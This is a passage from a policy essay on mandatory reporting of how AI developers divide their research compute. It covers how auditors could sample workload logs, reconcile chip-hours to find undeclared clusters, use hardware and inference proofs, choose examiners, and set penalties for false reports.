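The recommendation gives no separate reason for leaving compute breakdowns out of the law, but the authors' general tests for good policy suggest two. They want measures that have few downsides if automated research turns out to be harmless, and they don't want to create a regulator that someone could misuse. In a shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues add that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides. Anyone with those doubts has reason to be wary of compulsory reports, since Lifland presents them as a first step toward pacing. Hyperdimensional raises a related worry, that fear of AI improving itself will lead to policies that treat any use of AI in AI research as suspect.

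Those concerns are better reasons to limit a reporting law than to reject one. Congress could require reports without capping research, and require a separate vote for any cap. ARI's plan already expires after nine years unless Congress renews it.

Under voluntary disclosure, the companies with the most to hide can decline to report. ARI wants reporting to be mandatory and uniform for this reason. The AI Futures Project thinks companies are unlikely to share such information on their own because it isn't in their competitive interest. The public record of how companies divide their research compute in 2026 is little more than two percentages from Anthropic, covering one week. If the public interest outweighs commercial sensitivity, as Fist and colleagues say, it is hard to see why each company should be free to refuse.

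Their caution makes more sense as an argument about timing. Nobody has tested the categories, and in the specimen the share of autonomous work could be 18% or 85% depending on the definition. A law passed now might lock in a poor definition. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government could test ways to verify compute shares before enforcing any limit. A few months of trial reports would probably expose the worst problems with the definitions.

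Fist and colleagues also accept that some sensitive information should go only to the government. A confidential monthly filing, required of a handful of large developers after a trial, would be a much smaller step than the public mandate they reject.

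## Checking whether a compute report is true

A compute report can be on time and correctly formatted but still wrong. Lifland divides the auditor's job into checking that the company used its disclosed compute as it claims and checking that it had no other compute.

A company can pass one check and fail the other. Suppose the company from the three-month ledger relabels 10 million H100-hours of research as customer service. Its log still adds up to 72 million, so nothing is missing. If it leaves a rented cluster out of the log instead, every label in the log may be correct. Most kinds of evidence help more with one check than with the other:

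| Evidence | Did the company use the recorded compute as stated? | Is any compute missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Workload log | The main record, but the company writes it | Shows unexplained hours on known chips |
| Sample of projects | Shows whether labels fit the work | Little help |
| Customer billing | Tests the hours claimed for customers | Little help |
| Cloud bills | Little help | Reveal rented chips that the company left out |
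| Chip inventory | Little help | Sets the number of hours the company must explain |
| Electricity use | Rough check on how busy the chips were | Can reveal a large undeclared cluster |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Can expose deliberate relabelling | Can expose hidden sites or accounts |

### Checking the labels

An auditor can pick jobs from the log at random, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its compute, then read the code and question the people who ran them. Because the auditor works in confidence, they can check many more than the 30 projects that Dean and Larsen want companies to describe in public. With 149 draws, the auditor has a 95% chance of picking a disguised project that used 2% of the reported non-capabilities compute. If the auditor would see through the disguise only half the time, a 95% chance of detecting the project requires about 300 draws.

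Sampling works only if the company can't edit the log once it knows which jobs the auditor has picked. One solution is for the company to hand over a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry as soon as the job ends. This is a short code calculated from the entry, and it would no longer match if the entry were edited. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verifying AI agreements, calls for tamper-evident records of individual workloads because even correct figures for a model's training FLOP, or for the split between training and inference, give little information about whether a developer followed more detailed rules. The essay assumes the hardest case, in which two hostile states check on each other. A regulator that can demand documents and question staff needs less elaborate proof, but it still has to check individual jobs, because relabelling them doesn't change the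 totals.

Billing records provide a separate check on the hours reported for serving customers, which the specimen report put at 13.7 million H100-hours. If the company serves the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier inference example at 10% utilisation, each H100 processes about 1.8 million tokens an hour, so those hours should correspond to about 2.4 × 10^13 tokens. If the bills covered only 1.6 × 10^13 tokens, they would account for about nine million hours and leave 4.7 million unexplained. Free users might account for the difference, since they don't receive bills, or the chips might have run less efficiently than the auditor assumed. The auditor would ask for token counts for free accounts and measured utilisation before suspecting that the report is false.

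A company can misreport its compute without anyone lying. Dean and Larsen worry about executives who deceive the auditor and about internal conspiracies hidden from executives, but also about staff who respond to a target by classifying borderline work in whatever way makes the figures look better. Whistleblowers are much less likely to expose this last problem because the people involved may believe their own labels. Dean and Larsen therefore recommend that each report explicitly deny the practices that worry them most, such as misclassifying capabilities work or having it done on outside compute. A specific denial forces someone to check before signing and makes a false report easier to punish.

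The AI Futures Project's proposed requirement to publish the code and results of safety research would avoid some of the classification problem. A company that did capabilities research under the safety label would fund the work alone but have to share the results with its competitors. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work, which is easier than judging its purpose. But companies might keep their best production code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the research less useful.

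### Looking for missing compute

The basic test for missing compute is an accounting identity:

chips available × hours available = reported use + idle time

Suppose the example company has 80,000 H100s in data centres it controls and rents another 20,000 from a cloud company. Together, these chips provide 72 million H100-hours over a 30-day month. The company reports 67 million hours used and five million idle, which add up to the total.

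The auditor then gets the cloud company's bill, which lists another 6,000 chips from day 16 onward. Over 15 days, those chips could have supplied 2.16 million chip-hours, or 3% of the reported total. The auditor asks for delivery records, software logs of when each machine was running, and a list of accounts with access.

The delivery records show that the cloud company handed over 2,000 of the chips ten days late, so 480,000 of the hours were never available. Another 3,000 chips were installed but not yet in use, which accounts for 1.08 million hours. The access list shows that a research team used the remaining 600,000 hours through an account that nobody had connected to the company's workload log.

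| Millions of H100-hours | Original report | Corrected report |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the company's own data centres | 57.60 | 57.60 |
| Chips rented all month | 14.40 | 14.40 |
| Chips added during the month | 0 | 1.68 |
| **Total available** | **72.00** | **73.68** |
| Used | 67.00 | 67.60 |
| Idle | 5.00 | 6.08 |
| **Total accounted for** | **72.00** | **73.68** |

Most of the gap was harmless, which will probably be common when a company is adding chips quickly. The missing use was 0.8% of capacity, or about 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilisation. But if the same account supplied that much to one model every month, the model would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP within a year, and an auditor who ignores every gap below 1% would never notice. Keeping a running total of the gaps would work better, because honest mistakes should partly cancel over time, while a hidden project pushes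 the total in the same direction every month.

The identity can't reveal missing chips if the inventory omits the same chips as the log. The original report balanced because the company had left the 6,000 chips out of both. The inventory therefore needs outside sources, such as chip makers' sales records, cloud contracts and physical counts. A physical count is a realistic request. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny over American export controls, said in November 2026 that it had hired an American law firm to lead a full count of its GPUs, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Hires US Law Firm to Audit GPUs*.

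A compute inventory should list every chip the developer can use, with the dates on which access began and ended, because ownership is a poor guide to which chips belong on the list. Law Street Media's *Hard Questions for SEC about Google, Meta* reports that Meta holds 20% of the joint venture behind its giant Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, while the investment firm Blue Owl holds 80%. Meta's auditor accepted the company's accounting but called the judgement about who controls the venture especially challenging. The article also cites a Financial Times report that large cloud companies have $1.5 trillion in lease commitments, about $1 trillion of which doesn't yet appear in their financial statements.

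Electricity meters offer a cruder check. Suppose each chip, with its share of cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts when busy and 0.5 when idle. The original report would imply about 96 gigawatt-hours for the month. The 600,000 missing hours would add 0.8 gigawatt-hours, less than 1%, and a week of hot weather could easily hide that. An undeclared cluster of 20,000 busy chips would add about 20 gigawatt-hours, which would be hard to miss, but only if the cluster's site was metered. A meter at a shared cloud data centre also records what other customers use.

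### The 6% estimate

Dean and Larsen argue that auditing measures beyond the baseline method of logging, classifying and disclosing workloads could limit error to about 6%, even if a company were under significant pressure to misreport. (This figure is unrelated to Anthropic's 6% safety share.) The estimate is a forecast about their proposed system, not the result of a trial. They write in the introduction that they published the proposal relatively quickly and aren't very confident in any given detail.

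If the error were six percentage points of total compute, it would be 4.3 million hours a month at the specimen company. At 40% utilisation, that is enough to train a model past 10^25 FLOP in about seven weeks, though reaching 10^26 would take 16 months. An audit with that much error would show roughly how the company divides its compute but could miss a model that the EU regulates.

The same error matters a lot under a strict limit. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping capabilities R&D at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration in AI progress, by a year. A company that reported 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. If the 6% were instead a relative error in the capabilities figure, the true share would be at most about 16%. Either error seems tolerable in a report that only informs the government, but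 to enforce a cap, the government would need to know which kind of error the audit had. A trial with a few planted mistakes would be a good way to find out.

### What hardware can help prove

The auditor's evidence so far comes mostly from records and people, but chips and data centres could provide some of it directly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or controlling the use of AI chips. These are separate from the inference mechanisms discussed earlier. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on figures that companies report themselves, and that none of them has established an independent technical way to verify reported training compute. The newer American state laws don't fill this gap because they don't require companies to report a compute figure.

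| Readiness | Mechanisms most useful for a compute report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing and usage records | Each provider sees only its own part |
| Deployable now | Software that identifies AI training from power, network and chip activity | Researchers haven't systematically tested it against deliberate evasion |
| Deployable now | Power monitoring | Can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing |
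| Deployable now | Physical inspection | Labour-intensive, with no continuous view |
| Near-term | Chip registries and software that checks a chip's location | Need engineering work and cooperation between organisations |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip, proof of training, secure hardware that attests to a workload | Not ready to check frontier training |
| Speculative | Requiring several parties to approve a training run cryptographically | No prototype |

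Ansari also rates export controls, cloud companies' power to cut off customers, and compute reporting as deployable. These measures can support a reporting system but don't show whether a particular report is true.

The ratings are sensible, but "deployable" covers tools of very different strength. Software that identifies AI training has reached 95% accuracy across ten model designs, in tests where nobody tried to disguise the workload. Even perfect accuracy wouldn't show whether the training was for safety or capabilities. No published study has measured how often power monitoring misidentifies other computing as AI training.

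Proposals to keep records on the chips themselves go back several years. Ansari describes one by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, in which a chip's built-in software would periodically save fingerprints of a model's weights for inspectors to check. Another researcher, Petrie, designed small security blocks that would deduct each authorised computation from an allowance. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations and memory use, but engineers built them for debugging, and someone who controls the chip's firmware may be able to interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop governance features, which would then take four more years to become widespread. If the work had started in April 2026, the features would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

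A related idea, proof of training, would let an auditor check a training run by repeating only part of it. The company saves the model's weights at intervals, along with a record of which data came next. The auditor reruns a randomly chosen stretch and sees whether the result matches the next saved copy. This could confirm that a declared run happened as described, but researchers still have to make the method secure and efficient. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, considers it harder to check that training stays below a FLOP limit than that chips run only inference. Usage reports under a threshold law face the harder problem, because their most important entry is a training total.

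Inference proofs have advanced since Ansari's paper. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it takes about 72 times as much compute as ordinary inference, which is too much to use it for every request. Spot checks look much more practical. At the prototype's speed of 110 tokens a second, one H100 could produce proofs for 300 replies of 1,024 tokens in about 47 minutes. If 1% of replies came from a model other than the one in the log, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Larger models would probably take longer than the one Anthropic tested, which uses about 17 billion parameters per token.

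FlashProve can test an entry in the log but can't show that the log is complete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to show that a known cluster ran no undeclared workloads, using evidence protected from tampering by the operator. It doesn't address whether the declared workloads followed the rules. Independent evidence is valuable because current GPUs provide limited trusted data about their own activity, and a capable adversary can modify them (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026). Neither approach would find a cluster the auditor doesn't know about.

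Assessments of whether verification tools are ready can seem to disagree much more than they do. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders can verify now or soon. David (in Somerville) (2026), who isn't an expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for verifying a treaty aren't ready to deploy, but he has in mind states with strong reasons to cheat. A domestic regulator has an easier task. Ansari argues that safeguards against commercial companies only have to make evasion cost more than compliance. Records, inspections and harsh penalties might achieve that without any new chips.

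Governments could pay for better verification tools while using the existing ones. The Institute for Progress recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and funding verification research through DARPA and the National Science Foundation. A working data centre would show how much verification slows ordinary work, which laboratory prototypes can't show.

### Choosing the auditor

Cloud companies already have much of the evidence, because they know how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Ansari describes a proposal for them to track accumulated chip-hours and issue warnings as a customer approaches a regulatory threshold. But they would make poor sole auditors. A developer can rent from several providers and run its own data centres, so a provider may not see the total. Providers also have commercial interests in the result. SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic and develops competing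 models, so it has reasons both to keep a valuable customer happy and to learn what that customer is doing. Cloud companies are better placed to supply bills and delivery records to a separate auditor.

ARI proposes that government examiners do all the safety examinations at first, because no healthy market of independent verifiers exists. A standing team would watch each developer's practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Accredited private verifiers could join later. In the final phase, a developer would choose one verifier for each area of risk and the government would assign another. The government would also still do some examinations itself. Whistleblower reports could prompt an extra examination at any time.

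ARI designed those phases for safety practices, but they would suit compute reports too. Government examiners can compare several companies' filings and get supplier records that a private auditor may have no power to demand. ARI expects the volume of work to become the main constraint. An official with access to a company's logs could leak them or use them to pressure the company, which is a good reason to restrict access and let companies challenge the examiners' findings.

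Private auditors can add staff faster, but the companies they audit usually pay them. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares them with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans and could switch to a more compliant competitor if they disliked a rating. Government certification didn't stop the agencies from rating risky loans highly. Scholl adds that the accountants for FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000.

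The comparison is strongest for judgements about whether a model is safe. An auditor has less freedom when reconciling hours, because another auditor can repeat the calculation and see whether they add up. Deciding which projects count as capabilities work leaves much more room to please a client. Having the government assign the auditor and set the fee would remove much of the incentive to do so, even if the company paid the bill. The Illinois ban on auditors with a financial interest in the company helps, but an auditor may still want to be hired again.

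Whoever checks a compute report needs extensive access, because an auditor who sees only a finished spreadsheet can verify little beyond the arithmetic. The AI Futures Project wants auditors to act like privileged employees, able to look inside the company and check that work reported as customer inference served customers.

### The White House auditor commitments

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, but their published commitments don't mention compute reports. The promise is part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

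According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is due to have an in-house team and an outside auditor in place by 31 December "to monitor model safety". The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

The auditors assess whether each company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. An auditor might look at compute logs, for example to see whether the monitoring covers every cluster, but the accord doesn't require it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so six auditors could do quite different work.

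The companies will meet regularly to set standards, and they could agree to add a monthly capacity reconciliation. This would be a modest addition to the work of an auditor who already had access to their systems. Nvidia's participation could be especially useful because its sales records would help check the other companies' chip inventories.

### Penalties and corrected errors

The penalty for a false compute report should reflect what the company gained from it. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of its AI law. At $2 an hour, that would pay for 500,000 H100-hours, fewer than the 600,000 missing from the report in the example. A large developer might treat such a fine as a small addition to its compute bill. A reporting law could instead follow the Commerce Department's abandoned cloud rule and set fines at a multiple of the value of the hidden compute.

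Companies will also make honest mistakes, especially in the first year. ARI's exemption for errors corrected in good faith would cover those, but it needs a time limit. Otherwise a company could leave out a cluster, wait to see whether the auditor noticed, and call the omission a mistake if caught. A reasonable rule would protect companies that file a correction within, say, ten business days of discovering the error and explain its cause.

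In the example, the company would avoid a penalty if its own staff found the unconnected account and promptly reported the 600,000 hours. It would have a weaker case if the auditor found the account first, and almost none if emails showed that managers had known about it for three months. Repeated corrections in the same direction should prompt a closer look even if each one arrives on time.

Corrections are harder to handle if the law caps research compute, because a corrected figure may reveal that the company broke the cap. Full immunity would let companies break the cap and confess afterwards, but the full penalty would discourage them from confessing. The law could drop the penalty for the false report, keep a reduced one for breaking the cap, and require the company to cut its research compute by the excess the following month.
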